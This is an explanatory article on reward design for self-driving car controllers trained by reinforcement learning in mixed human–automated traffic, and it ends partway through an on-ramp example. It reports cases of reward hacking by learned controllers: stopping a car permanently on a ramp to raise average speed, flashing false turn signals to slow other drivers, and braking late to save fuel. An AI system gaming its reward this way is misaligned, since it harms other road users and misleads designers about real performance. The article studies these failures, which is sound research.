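# Reward design for self-driving cars that steer traffic among human drivers

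## What is mixed autonomy traffic, and how can a few cars change the flow?

In mixed autonomy traffic, computers drive some of the vehicles and people drive the rest. *Flow* (Wu, Kreidieh et al., 2017) uses the term for any mix between no automated vehicles and only automated vehicles. Earlier work mostly studied those two extremes. A lone self-driving car barely affects the traffic around it, while a road full of them is a problem of coordination among machines. Between the extremes, the automated cars can change the traffic flow but can't fully control it.

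A controlled vehicle is one whose speed or acceleration is set by a controller, though a person may still steer. The penetration rate is the share of vehicles on the road that are controlled. Even a few per cent can change the flow, because in a busy lane everybody behind a car has to adapt to it. Researchers have used this effect to smooth out jams, at first with controllers they wrote by hand and later with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score called the reward. Whoever writes the reward decides what counts as good traffic for many drivers who never chose the controller.

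### How a wave forms, and how one car absorbs it

A stop-and-go wave is a band of slow traffic that travels backwards along a road without an obstacle to cause it. It can start when one driver in a line of closely spaced cars slows slightly. The driver behind reacts after the gap has begun to shrink, and so brakes slightly harder to match the lower speed and restore the gap. The next driver brakes harder still, and eventually a driver further back stops altogether. Cars leave the front of the jam one at a time while others join the rear, so the jam moves backwards, at about 15 km/h. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing report this speed for real freeways and reproduce it in simulation in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*.

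Whether this happens depends on traffic density. In the simulations of Treiber and colleagues, sparse traffic and almost packed traffic are both stable, while small disturbances grow at intermediate densities. In another range of densities, small disturbances die out but large ones do not. *I-24 MOTION* (2023) describes three episodes of morning waves on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, where cameras follow every vehicle along about four miles of road. At a fixed point, a full cycle of slowing down and speeding up took between 1.8 and 5 minutes, and speeds swung by 11 to 34 mph.

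A car caught in a wave alternates between driving too fast and standing still. The remedy is to hold the car's average speed over a whole cycle, which covers the same distance in the same time with hardly any braking. A gap opens when the car ahead speeds up and closes when it brakes for the next jam. The gap absorbs these changes in speed, so the drivers behind follow a car that moves evenly.

A steady car has to drive at the right speed, though. If it drives too slowly, the gap in front grows and it delays everyone behind it. If it drives too fast, it closes the gap and has to brake like the other cars.

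### The ring-road experiment

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tried this with 21 or 22 real cars on a single-lane circular track 260 metres around. The layout came from Sugiyama and colleagues, who had shown that human drivers on such a ring produce waves even without a bottleneck or lane changes. One car could switch between ordinary driving and computer control of its speed, with a person steering throughout. University employees drove the others. The researchers told them to drive as if in rush hour and to "put an emphasis on catching up to the vehicle ahead" if a gap opened. This was meant to stop the human drivers from smoothing the waves themselves, but it may also have made them keener to close gaps than many commuters are.

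None of the controllers in this experiment involved learning. In Experiment A the car ran a hand-written rule called FollowerStopper, and the researchers set its desired speed. The car drives at that speed when the gap ahead is safe. If the gap falls below 6 metres, the rule starts to blend in the speed of the car in front, and at 4.5 metres it commands a stop. Both distances grow when the car is closing in on the one ahead. At a closing speed of 3 m/s, the 6-metre threshold becomes 15 metres and the 4.5-metre threshold becomes 7.5 metres.

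A wave appeared after 79 seconds. The controller took over at 126 seconds with a desired speed of 6.5 m/s, and the wave weakened but did not disappear. Traffic ran nearly smoothly when the researchers raised the desired speed to 7.0 and then 7.5 m/s. The wave came back when they raised it to 8.0 m/s, slightly faster than the overall traffic.

In Experiment B, a trained person drove the car at a speed that an outside observer had calculated. In Experiment C, the controller estimated the average speed from the car's last 38 seconds of driving, roughly one lap, without outside help.

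| Run | Control of the one car | Other drivers | Standard deviation of speed | Fuel per km | Hard braking | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | FollowerStopper | 20 | −80.8% | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
| B | Trained person | 20 | −49.5% | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
| C | Own speed estimate | 21 | −54.7% | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

Throughput is the number of vehicles that pass a point per unit of time. Experiment A had the largest savings. All the percentages compare the first period of waves with the best period with the control active, and in Experiment A each of those periods lasted only about 50 seconds. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that one car can dissolve a wave, but weaker evidence about how much fuel a commuter would save over a month.

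In Experiment B, a person got much of the benefit without automation, so the effect comes from the manner of driving. Experiment C is more interesting for reward design. The waves shrank and fuel use fell by more than a quarter, but throughput fell slightly because the controller lowered the average speed a little. Whether the run counts as a success therefore depends on whether it is scored on fuel or throughput.

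A ring also has no second lane, so nobody can cut into the gap. Stern and colleagues call lane changing the central difficulty on a real freeway, because large gaps encourage lane changes, which can start new waves. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence from a freeway. It reports smaller swings in speed among the vehicles when a single controlled car drove in one of four lanes during a 100-car test on Interstate 24.

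### A formula for the human driver

Most of this research uses simulation because experiments with real cars on a track are slow and expensive. The simulated human drivers usually follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber and colleagues devised. It calculates a driver's acceleration from three quantities: the driver's speed v, the bumper-to-bumper gap s to the car ahead, and the closing speed Δv, defined as the driver's speed minus the speed of the car ahead.

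acceleration = a × [ 1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (S / s)² ]

S = s₀ + v × T + v × Δv / (2√(ab))

The 1 inside the bracket represents the driver's urge to speed up, and a is the acceleration from rest on an empty road. The term (v / v₀)⁴ cancels that urge as the driver nears the desired speed v₀. The exponent is adjustable but usually set to 4. The last term represents braking. It compares the desired gap, S, with the actual gap, s, and grows quickly once s is smaller than S.

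The desired gap S has three parts. Drivers keep a distance s₀ even at a standstill, add the distance they cover in T seconds, and add more when they are closing in on the car ahead. The last part depends on b, the braking rate the driver finds comfortable. Many implementations also keep S from dropping below s₀.

Wu and colleagues use round values that suit a calculation by hand: v₀ = 30 m/s, T = 1 s, a = 1 m/s², b = 1.5 m/s² and s₀ = 2 m. Suppose a driver travels at 10 m/s, 15 metres behind a car that does 8 m/s. The closing speed is 2 m/s and 2√(1 × 1.5) is about 2.45, so the desired gap is

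S = 2 + 10 × 1 + (10 × 2) / 2.45 ≈ 20.2 m.

The speed term is (10/30)⁴ ≈ 0.01 and the braking term is (20.2/15)² ≈ 1.81. The acceleration is therefore 1 × (1 − 0.01 − 1.81) = −0.82 m/s², which is gentle braking. If the car ahead were also travelling at 10 m/s, the desired gap would be 12 metres and the driver would accelerate at about 0.35 m/s². A 2 m/s (about 7 km/h) drop in the leader's speed is enough to make the driver brake instead of accelerate, and the car behind then responds to that change.

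Treiber and colleagues also find that waves grow more readily when drivers accelerate slowly (small a), follow closely (small T), or brake late and hard (large b).

The same formula gives a maximum speed for traffic on the ring. Twenty-two cars, each 5 metres long, on a 260-metre track leave 150 metres of empty road, or about 6.8 metres per gap. If everybody drives at one constant speed, the closing speed is zero and the desired gap is 2 + v metres, which matches the available gap when v is about 4.8 m/s. Wu and colleagues give 4.82 m/s. Simulated human drivers do not stay at that speed because the steady flow is unstable, and the slightest noise creates waves and lowers the average speed.

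Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, acknowledge that models like the IDM capture large-scale patterns such as waves, but find that they poorly reproduce how much individual drivers differ and adapt. A controller trained among IDM drivers has therefore been exposed only to fairly uniform driving behavior.

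### Reinforcement learning, with a car as the learner

With reinforcement learning, the designer needs to know little about traffic. At each time step, the controller receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward. In the ring simulation of Wu and colleagues, the observation is the car's own speed, its speed relative to the car ahead and the distance to that car, and the action is an acceleration. The reward combines the average speed of all 22 vehicles with a penalty for harsh control. The policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, is a very small neural network, which in its simplest version has two hidden layers of three units each.

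Training tries to make the sum of rewards over a whole run as large as possible, with later rewards counting a little less:

return = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and Wu and colleagues set it to 0.999. Their simulation takes ten steps per second, so a reward one minute ahead still has a weight of 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.55. A long horizon matters because the controlled car has to give up some speed now, by letting a gap open, to avoid a wave that would arrive up to a lap later. A small γ would give that later benefit very little weight.

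Each simulated run lasts 300 seconds. For the first 75, the controlled car follows the IDM like the other cars, which gives a wave time to form. The policy then takes over, choosing its actions partly at random so that it tries many variations over many runs. The training algorithm compares the returns and adjusts the network to make actions that led to high returns more likely. *Flow*, a companion paper on the same software by Kheterpal, Parvate and colleagues, describes how this cycle of runs and updates repeats until the average return stops rising. The ring policy took six million samples to train. At ten samples per second, that is about a week of continuous driving, which three processors simulated in six hours. Training among 21 human drivers would be impractical, especially since the 22nd car would start with an untrained policy.

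The learned policies brought traffic on the 260-metre ring close to its maximum speed of 4.82 m/s. FollowerStopper reached 4.15 m/s at the highest fixed setting that still removed the waves. The learned policies also worked on rings somewhat shorter and longer than any they had trained on.

They did so partly by leaving larger gaps than the hand-written controllers. A large gap does no harm on a single-lane ring, and the reward had no term for gap size. Wu and colleagues point out that smaller gaps would be better on roads with more lanes, because they discourage other drivers from cutting in, and suggest accounting for this when designing rewards for such roads. The learned behavior scored very well on the ring, but its large gaps would have a side effect on other drivers on multi-lane roads.

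### Flow and its road layouts

Flow, the software behind these results, is free and open source. It connects SUMO, a simulator that moves every vehicle individually, to libraries of reinforcement learning algorithms. At each step the library sends Flow an action, Flow applies it to the controlled vehicles, SUMO advances the traffic, and Flow computes the new observation and reward. The user chooses the roads, the mix of vehicles and the reward, and can change each separately, for example to run the same traffic under a different reward.

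Each of Flow's standard layouts isolates a different traffic problem. The ring produces only waves. The figure eight joins two loops at a crossing where cars have to take turns. Wu and colleagues ran 14 vehicles there, and controlling one of them raised the average speed by 57% over human driving. In the merge layout, cars from an on-ramp have to join the main stream. The bottleneck, a simplified version of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, narrows from four lanes to two and then to one. Intersections, singly or in a grid, add cross traffic, and there the learned controller may run the traffic lights instead of the cars. Flow can also import real street maps.

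Vinitsky, Kreidieh and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarks for reinforcement learning in mixed-autonomy traffic*, turned layouts like these into four standard problems so researchers could compare algorithms. Later work has moved towards messier roads. *Optimizing Efficiency of Mixed Traffic through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 444 scenarios on converted maps. It switches off the traffic signals and the simulator's right-of-way rules, so the controlled vehicles have to sort out who goes first.

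On a ring, all the cars are in the same queue, so a smoother flow helps every driver about equally. At a merge or a crossing, letting one driver go makes another wait, so controlling traffic there involves a moral choice about who waits.

### The true objective and its stand-in

The designers' true objective is traffic with short journeys, low fuel use, few sudden stops and perhaps nobody stuck for ten minutes at a side road. Some of these goals are hard to measure, and some conflict. Training requires one number per time step, so designers use a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the true objective. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) explain in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that designers use proxies because they are easier to measure or optimise than the true objective.

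Researchers distinguish three ways a proxy can go wrong, using traffic as an example. Misweighting means including the right things in the wrong proportions. For instance, a designer may care about both commute time and carbon emissions but give too little weight to the accelerations that burn fuel. An ontological error replaces the intended quantity with a different one. Long commutes and low average speed both sound like definitions of congestion, but one can improve without the other. An error of scope measures the right thing in too small an area. If a city monitors speeds only on its highways, a controller can improve the figures by pushing congestion onto local streets.

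Reward hacking occurs when a policy scores well on the proxy through behaviour that does badly on the true objective. This can happen without any malfunction, since the training has done what it was set up to do. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a proxy is safe in the strict sense that a higher expected score on it can never mean a lower expected score on the true reward. If every possible policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is almost never safe, because one of the two rewards has to be constant, and a constant reward cannot train anything. The theorem covers all conceivable policies, so it does not show that any particular traffic reward will fail, but it does rule out a useful proxy that is safe for every policy.

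*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test: compare the trained policy with an ordinary one. In its traffic example, the true reward is the negative of the total commute time of all vehicles, and the ordinary policy is typical human driving. If training on the proxy makes the total commute time longer than it would be with human drivers, the result counts as reward hacking. Wu and colleagues had used human driving as a minimum standard for much the same reason, since there is little point in using a controller that does worse than a person.

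The test is sensible, but a total doesn't show how the gains and losses are distributed among drivers. A policy that saves 500 drivers ten seconds each and delays one driver by an hour still reduces total travel time, because it saves 5,000 seconds and adds 3,600. Whether that is acceptable depends on who the one driver is and what they agreed to, which the total doesn't include.

The controlled vehicle's passengers chose to ride in it, though the policy may hold them back for the benefit of others. Drivers behind it gain most from smooth flow, but in a single lane they cannot pass and must accept its speed. Drivers on an on-ramp need it to leave them room, and cross traffic at a junction without signals needs it to yield. Stern and colleagues observe that the automated car counteracts what the human drivers around it would otherwise do, rather than working together with them. On their track,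 the drivers knew which car it was, and the researchers asked them not to guess when the computer had taken over.

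## What do average speed, throughput, travel time and fuel use each reward?

An average, like a total, can hide which drivers are worse off when traffic flows more smoothly. How much it hides depends on which vehicles the formula counts, on which stretch of road, and for how long. The table defines five common measures. In the formulas, vᵢ is the speed of vehicle i and n is the number of vehicles on the measured road at one moment. Free-flow speed is the speed a driver would hold on an empty road.

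| Measure | Formula | Whom it counts, where and when | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n | Every vehicle on the measured road at that moment | Vehicles that have left or are still waiting to get in |
| Throughput | vehicles that exit / length of the period | Each vehicle once, as it crosses the exit line | Vehicles still inside at the end, and how long anyone took |
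| Mean travel time | sum of (exit time − entry time) / number of trips | Each finished trip, from entry to exit | Unfinished trips, and any wait before entry |
| Mean delay | mean of (travel time − distance / free-flow speed) | The same trips, but only the time lost compared with an empty road | As for travel time |
| Fuel per distance | total fuel / total distance | All vehicles on the measured road during the period | Fuel burnt elsewhere, or before and after the period |

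The last column matters little on a closed ring, where no cars enter or leave, but it matters a lot on an open road. *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections* (Yan and Wu, 2021) simulates junctions where cars arrive at a fixed rate, and deletes an arriving car if congestion leaves no room on the entry lane. *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2022) does the same on its open roads, and also removes cars that collide. Deleting arriving cars means that average speed and travel time omit drivers who would really be queuing beyond the edge of the map. Throughput is lower only because those drivers never exit.

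The choice of measurement period can also hide delays. Yan and colleagues let a finished policy run for up to 1,500 seconds before they start measuring, so that the traffic can settle. On the figure eight, their controlled car slows down until the other cars have bunched up behind it, then leads them around in single file so that they cross the junction without taking turns. The reported speeds therefore leave out the time the other drivers lost while the line formed. Vinitsky (2022), in *From sim-to-real*, warns of a similar problem on rings, where an optimal policy may be to slow to a stop and then accelerate gently to the steady speed. This works on a ring because the same cars keep circulating and eventually recover the lost time, but drivers on a highway might exit before they recover it.

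### Why speed and travel time can rank traffic in opposite order

Suppose ten cars have to cover 1,000 metres. In one case, nine drive at 30 m/s and one crawls at 3 m/s:

mean speed = (9 × 30 + 3) / 10 = 27.3 m/s

mean travel time = (9 × 33.3 + 333.3) / 10 = 63.3 s

In the other case, all ten cars drive at 20 m/s. Their mean speed is lower, but so is their mean travel time, at 50 seconds. A reward for average speed therefore favours the traffic with the crawling car, while a reward for short travel time favours the even traffic.

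Travel time is distance divided by speed, so the same change in speed affects a slow car's travel time far more than a fast car's. Suppose that, over one kilometre, nine drivers speed up from 20 to 30 m/s and a tenth slows from 20 to 3 m/s. The nine save 16.7 seconds each, or 150 seconds in total, but the tenth loses 283.3 seconds, so total travel time rises. Average speed also rises, because nine gains of 10 m/s outweigh one loss of 17 m/s. Average speed gives equal credit for raising a car from 30 to 31 m/s, which saves about one second, and for raising it from 3 to 4 m/s, which saves 83. A stationary car adds zero to the sum of speeds however long it stands there, while its travel time keeps growing.

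The 27.3 m/s is the average speed in a snapshot with all ten cars on the road. Dividing total distance by total time gives 10,000 / 633.3 = 15.8 m/s, and by this measure, as by travel time, the even traffic is better. If cars kept arriving in the same mix, snapshots would eventually give 15.8 m/s too, because each slow car stays ten times as long as a fast one and slow cars would come to make up just over half of those present. Average speed over the vehicles present therefore reflects the slow cars' longer stays if those cars can accumulate inside the measured area. It doesn't where only a few of them fit, as on a short on-ramp, and the rest have to queue outside.

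A designer who wants to reward low delay doesn't have to wait until each trip ends. At every time step of length Δt, each vehicle on the road can incur a cost:

cost of vehicle i = (1 − vᵢ / free-flow speed) × Δt

Over a trip, the Δt terms add up to the travel time and the vᵢ × Δt terms add up to the distance, so the total penalty equals the delay. With a free-flow speed of 30 m/s, the total delay is 300 seconds for the traffic with the crawling car and 167 seconds for the even traffic. This works only if the reward sums the penalties over vehicles. If it averages them at each step, a stuck car adds less to the penalty when there are more moving cars around it, which is the same problem the snapshot has.

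Yan and Wu give a practical reason for not using total trip time. When more cars arrive than a junction can handle, the queue keeps growing, so the total depends on how long the simulation lasts. Outflow settles at a steady rate, which makes it more convenient for comparing controllers, but it doesn't measure the time drivers spend waiting in the growing queue.

### Rewards for average speed

Wu and colleagues carried their ring reward, average speed minus a cost for harsh control, over to their other layouts and adjusted only the cost to suit the actions available. Besides the result for one controlled car on the figure eight, they report these gains in average speed:

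| Layout | Controlled vehicles | Penetration rate | Gain in average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lane ring, 230 m | 3 of 22 | 14% | 4% |
| Single-lane ring, 230 m | 11 of 22 | 50% | 27% |
| Two-lane ring, 230 m | 6 of 44 | 14% | 6% |
| Figure eight | 14 of 14 | 100% | 150% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which reports gains of at least 40% in all cases with 5–10% of vehicles automated. The baseline explains part of the gap. The 6% gain on the two-lane ring compares 3.66 m/s with 3.45 m/s, the speed of perfectly steady human traffic. The gain over ordinary stop-and-go driving, which is slower, would be larger.

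In the single-lane experiments, the controlled cars drove in a row and learned to follow one another more closely than the simulated human drivers did. This left more road for the other cars, so the whole ring moved faster than steady human traffic. The lone controlled car had instead learned to keep a large gap, because training selects for whichever spacing raises the average speed in a given layout.

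Rewarding everyone's speed can lead a controlled car to drive differently than rewarding only its own speed. Yan and colleagues trained a policy on each reward. On a single-lane ring, both policies removed the waves, because the car cannot hold a high steady speed unless the others do. On a two-lane ring with 44 vehicles, where only the controlled car could change lanes, the policy trained on the car's own speed smoothed the outer lane, where the car drove, but had no useful effect on the inner one. The policy trained on everyone's speed smoothed both lanes without changing lanes. It flashed the car's turn signal at chosen moments, which made the simulated drivers in the inner lane slow down in anticipation of a lane change.

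Yan and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the SUMO simulator, though they note that real drivers may also slow for a car that seems about to move into their lane. The trick raised the average speed of the 44 vehicles. Whether it counts as reward hacking depends on what the designers wanted. If they wanted only faster traffic in the simulator, the policy achieved that, but few people would want a car to give false signals on public roads.

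### Rewards for throughput at a bottleneck

Throughput is a natural measure for a bottleneck because a jam there reduces the number of cars that can get through. Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL*, simulate a road that narrows from four lanes to two and then to one. With only human drivers, no congestion forms while fewer than 2,300 vehicles arrive per hour, but a jam is almost certain above 2,500. Outflow then falls to about 1,550 vehicles per hour, and the jam remains unless arrivals drop for a long time. Self-driving cars can prevent the jam by waiting before the road narrows and holding back the cars behind them, much as a traffic light there would.

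Each car acts separately, but all of them receive the same reward at each decision, once every 2.5 seconds:

reward = vehicles that left the road since the last decision / 50

At 1,800 vehicles per hour, 500 vehicles leave during a run of 1,000 seconds, and the rewards add up to 10. If the controlled cars drive into the bottleneck without pausing, the total is still slightly above 8. Good control therefore raises the total by only about a fifth, which is a weak signal to learn from. A car's decision to enter affects the outflow 20 or more steps later, when many other cars have also acted. One car waiting alone barely changes the inflow, so the cars have difficulty learning that a jam can clear.

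Even so, the trained controllers raised outflow above the 1,550 vehicles per hour of human traffic. With 3,500 vehicles arriving per hour and the richest set of sensor data, outflow was 1,817 per hour at a penetration rate of 5% and 2,034 at 40%. Those are gains of about 17% and 31%, slightly below the 20% and 33% in the paper's summary. At 40%, the cars matched a traffic light that metered the inflow. Each result comes from the best of 35 training runs, and no vehicle in the simulation could change lanes. When Vinitsky and colleagues allowed lane changes without retraining, outflow fell sharply at low penetration rates because human drivers switched into whichever lane had just started to move.

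The throughput reward also has the flaw of giving each controlled car a reason to stay on the road. A car receives rewards only while it is on the road, so once it exits, it gets nothing for the cars that leave later. Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate this with a game between two cars at the entrance. If both go, they cause congestion and each earns 1. If one goes, traffic flows well, but only the car that stayed behind earns the reward of 2. In each cell below, car 1's reward comes first.

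| | Car 2 goes | Car 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 goes | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Car 1 waits | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |

If both cars wait, either one would still earn zero by going alone. Mutual waiting is therefore a (weak) Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing its action alone. It would not be one if the departing car also received the 2. The cars can end up blocking the road even though they all share a reward for getting vehicles through it.

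The researchers inferred this problem from the incentives and did not report a trained policy that avoided leaving. To address it, they sent every exiting car back to the entrance during training so that it kept collecting rewards. They turned this off for testing because a policy might have learned to exploit being sent back.

Yan and colleagues also rewarded outflow on a bottleneck, where they controlled 20% of vehicles, and on a highway with an on-ramp, where they controlled 10% of the highway vehicles. Across their six layouts, they report typical improvements of 15–60% over simulated human driving. On the ramp layout, the controlled cars held highway traffic back upstream so that cars from the ramp could merge without forcing anyone to brake. The outflow reward happened to favour the merging drivers in this case, whereas an average-speed reward led another controller to block a ramp,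 as the next section describes.

### Yan and Wu's intersections

Yan and Wu used a reward with only two parts:

reward = vehicles that left the network − 5 × collisions

The researchers treated keeping collisions low as a secondary objective and added nothing else to guide training. The simulated junctions had no traffic lights, and all traffic went straight. For comparison, they searched for the traffic-light timing that gave the highest outflow for each combination of arrival rates, and removed the yellow phase so the lights lost no time.

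In a network of two junctions, the learned policies came close to this ideal, and did best with 33% of vehicles controlled. At 10%, the network might hold only three controlled cars at a time, too few to manage the junctions. Yan and Wu believe that 50% and 100% did worse because it is hard to train up to 30 cars to coordinate. At a single four-way junction, however, 50% clearly beat 33%, probably because there were more lanes to coordinate. The best penetration rate therefore depends on the road network, even with the same reward and training method.

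The cars learned to let groups through from one road and then the other, with larger groups from the busier road. This resembles a traffic light, although the reward included nothing about traffic lights. Grouping makes sense for throughput because a group can cross the junction at speed, whereas single cars that alternate each have to slow down.

Yan and Wu's baseline of well-timed traffic lights is harder to beat than human drivers at a junction without lights. Later intersection experiments by Yan and colleagues used a human-driven baseline in which one road had priority and cars on the other slowed almost to a stop. A large percentage gain over that baseline partly reflects its lack of a traffic light.

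The outflow term ignores which cars leave and how long they waited. A car adds one to the reward whether it leaves after five seconds or five minutes. The groups in Yan and Wu's example took turns, but a controller can earn the same reward from ten exits on a main road as from five on each of two roads. Fairness measures, which a later section covers, are meant to distinguish these cases. Yan and Wu did not consider fuel either, and they point out that their controller may waste some because it can only accelerate at a fixed rate, brake at a fixed rate or do neither.

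### Rewards for fuel economy

If a reward only penalises fuel consumption, the best solution is for everybody to stop, so the reward also has to include progress along the road. Vinitsky faced this problem in a simulation of about one mile of Interstate 210 near Los Angeles, with five to six lanes and 10% of vehicles controlled.

The natural goal is the distance travelled per gallon over the whole trip, but that number exists only once the trip is over. A reward that arrives so late gives the training little to work with. Vinitsky therefore charged each controlled car for energy at every step and paid it a bonus for progress:

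reward = −(energy used by the controlled car and the five vehicles behind it) + bonus

The bonus is 2.5 each time the car completes another 50 metres, and zero otherwise. Vinitsky acknowledges that this reward is no longer exactly equivalent to miles per gallon. The balance between energy use and progress now depends on the size of the bonus, which the designer has to choose.

The reward includes the five followers because the controlled car affects them most. It leaves out drivers further back and those in the next lane who have to deal with the car's gaps. The evaluation is broader and averages over all lanes, but it excludes a 12-minute warm-up and the uncontrolled sections at the edges of the network. Those sections help produce realistic traffic, but a controller that only moved a wave into one of them would appear to have removed it.

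To prevent another way of gaming the area, Vinitsky withheld the controller's GPS position from it. With that information, the controller might learn to recognise the entrance and block it, which would reduce the traffic inside and make fuel economy look better. Vinitsky anticipated this behaviour rather than observing it, and the precaution limits what the controller can observe without changing the reward.

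The trained controller improved fuel economy without reducing outflow when the traffic ahead moved at about 7 m/s or slower. In that range it did at least as well as FollowerStopper, the hand-written rule from the ring-road experiment, set to any fixed desired speed. Above 7 m/s the controller only braked, and outflow fell. Vinitsky suggests switching it off around that speed.

The controller saved fuel by accelerating gently nearly all the time and letting a separate safety system brake sharply at the last possible moment. This was efficient because, in the energy model, harder acceleration uses progressively more fuel and braking uses none. But the driver behind has to react to a car that brakes late and hard, and the reward includes that driver's fuel use but not their alarm or the risk of a crash.

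### Terms that designers add

A designer might try to prevent late braking by adding a term to the reward. Adding terms to steer training towards behaviour the designer expects to work is usually called reward shaping. One example is the acceleration penalty on the ring, which discourages jerky driving and encourages the car to settle at a constant speed. Yan and colleagues left it out, rewarded speed alone, and got similar results on the single-lane ring. The penalty may still be worth having for passengers' comfort, but the car did not need it to learn to remove waves.

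Earlier Flow experiments on the figure eight and at on-ramps, including the 2018 benchmarks, used a stronger hint by penalising vehicles for deviating from a hand-picked desired speed. Bottleneck studies gave a different kind of hint by restricting where the controlled cars could act. In the 2020 experiments, for instance, a car followed its learned policy only on the stretch just before the lanes narrowed, where waiting is useful.

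Yan and colleagues object that such hints take a lot of tuning and tie the result to human intuition, which may be poor in complicated traffic. They found that rewarding the final objective alone was enough on the figure eight. Their bottleneck results were more mixed. In lighter traffic, their unrestricted controller did better than a 2018 controller that acted only on chosen segments, but in heavy traffic it did worse. Designers who know something useful about the problem can still gain by building that knowledge into the design.

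A penalty on large gaps is meant to reduce the delays and cut-ins they cause. If the penalty is too heavy, though, the car can no longer absorb stop-and-go waves. The designer has to decide how large a gap is useful, which depends on the traffic.

Penalties for standing still are often needed because of the other terms. A stationary car has no acceleration to penalise, and in Vinitsky's case stopping was also the cheapest way to save energy. A progress bonus is one answer. A penalty on waiting time is another, and a 2025 paper on intersections and roundabouts, *Optimizing Efficiency of Mixed Traffic through Reinforcement Learning*, gives it the largest weight in its reward:

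reward = 1 × throughput + 2 × collision term + 5 × waiting term

The collision term is 1 if no vehicle crashes in a step and otherwise minus the number that do. The waiting term depends on W, the average waiting time of all vehicles in the simulation. It is 1 when W lies between 20 and 30 seconds, the range the researchers derived from traffic lights. Outside that range it is

waiting term = −|W − 25| / 25

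Oddly, this formula penalises waits that are too short as well as too long. An average wait of 5 seconds gives −0.8, the same as an average wait of 45 seconds. Taken literally, the term discourages a controller from doing much better than the traffic lights it replaces, and only the throughput term counteracts this.

SUMO also defines waiting time narrowly, as the number of seconds since a vehicle last moved faster than 0.1 m/s. A driver who spends ten minutes in a queue that inches forward every 20 seconds never has a recorded wait of more than 20 seconds.

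Throughput and waiting time can rank the same two systems in opposite order. With 40% of vehicles controlled, throughput was less than a third of what ordinary traffic lights achieved, but the average wait was 388 seconds, compared with 503 under the lights. The resetting counter may explain part of the shorter wait, since it records short waits for cars in a slowly creeping queue. The controlled cars did better on both measures only when they made up at least 90% of the traffic.

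## Why did a controller rewarded for average speed stop cars from merging?

Stopping one car can raise the average speed of all cars, even though the stopped car counts as zero, if the others speed up enough. Pan and colleagues found in 2022 that a controller can learn to exploit this. In their simulation of a highway on-ramp, the controller permanently stopped its own car on the ramp, so traffic on the main road never had to slow down to let it in. This raised the average speed but also the average commute time.

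### The on-ramp experiment

Pan and colleagues used Flow's merge layout, in which most of the
traffic is IDM drivers and a neural network drives the rest. For each vehicle it controls, the network receives the position and speed of that vehicle and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and returns an acceleration. These observations don't include how long any driver has been waiting. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reuses the simulation and reports that the network takes in 50 numbers and returns ten accelerations at each step of a 300-step run.

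The true objective is short commutes with little acceleration, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which reuses the simulation, describes it the same way. For the proxy, Pan and colleagues replaced commute time with the average speed of all vehicles.

Small networks trained on this proxy learned to merge the controlled car, which slowed traffic on the main road slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and kept it there. Vehicles on the main road greatly outnumber those on the ramp, so their extra speed raised the average more than the stopped cars lowered it.

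The larger networks scored higher than the small networks on the reward they were trained on, but lower on the true objective.

### What a stopped car does to the averages

Suppose 20 cars are on the main road and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, the others make room and all 21 drive at 25 m/s. If it stops on the ramp, the 20 cars on the main road drive at 30 m/s.

mean speed with merging = (21 × 25) / 21 = 25 m/s

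mean speed with the ramp blocked = (20 × 30 + 0) / 21 ≈ 28.6 m/s

Blocking the ramp therefore earns 14% more reward at every time step. To compare travel times, suppose each car has 1,000 metres to cover, and let t be the number of seconds since the ramp car arrived:

total travel time with merging = 21 × 40 = 840 s

total travel time with the ramp blocked = 20 × 33.3 + t ≈ 667 + t

The two totals are equal when t is about 173 seconds. Before then, blocking the ramp looks better on both travel time and speed.

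| Time the ramp car has been held | Mean travel time of the 21 cars so far |
|---|---|
| 60 s | 34.6 s |
| 173 s | 40.0 s (the same as with merging) |
| 10 minutes | 60.3 s |
| 1 hour | 203.2 s |

Average speed stays at 28.6 m/s whether the ramp car has waited a minute or an hour, as long as new cars replace those that leave the main road.

The example also shows why short simulation runs are risky. A designer who measured commute time over the first two minutes would conclude that blocking the ramp helps. The 300 steps used by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues would last 150 seconds at half a second per step, which is below the 173-second threshold. The exact threshold depends on the invented speeds, and in the real experiment the true reward did reflect the damage. But the designer may not know in advance how long a run must last for the harm to outgrow the benefit. If the measure includes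 only finished trips, even a very long run won't help, because the stopped car never finishes and the mean stays at 33.3 seconds.

### Why the queue matters

The example follows a single group of 21 cars, but on a real road cars keep arriving on both the highway and the ramp. Cui, Macke and colleagues simulate a merge with 2,000 cars per hour on the highway and 200 on the ramp in *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* (2021). We can combine these arrival rates with the example's invented speeds.

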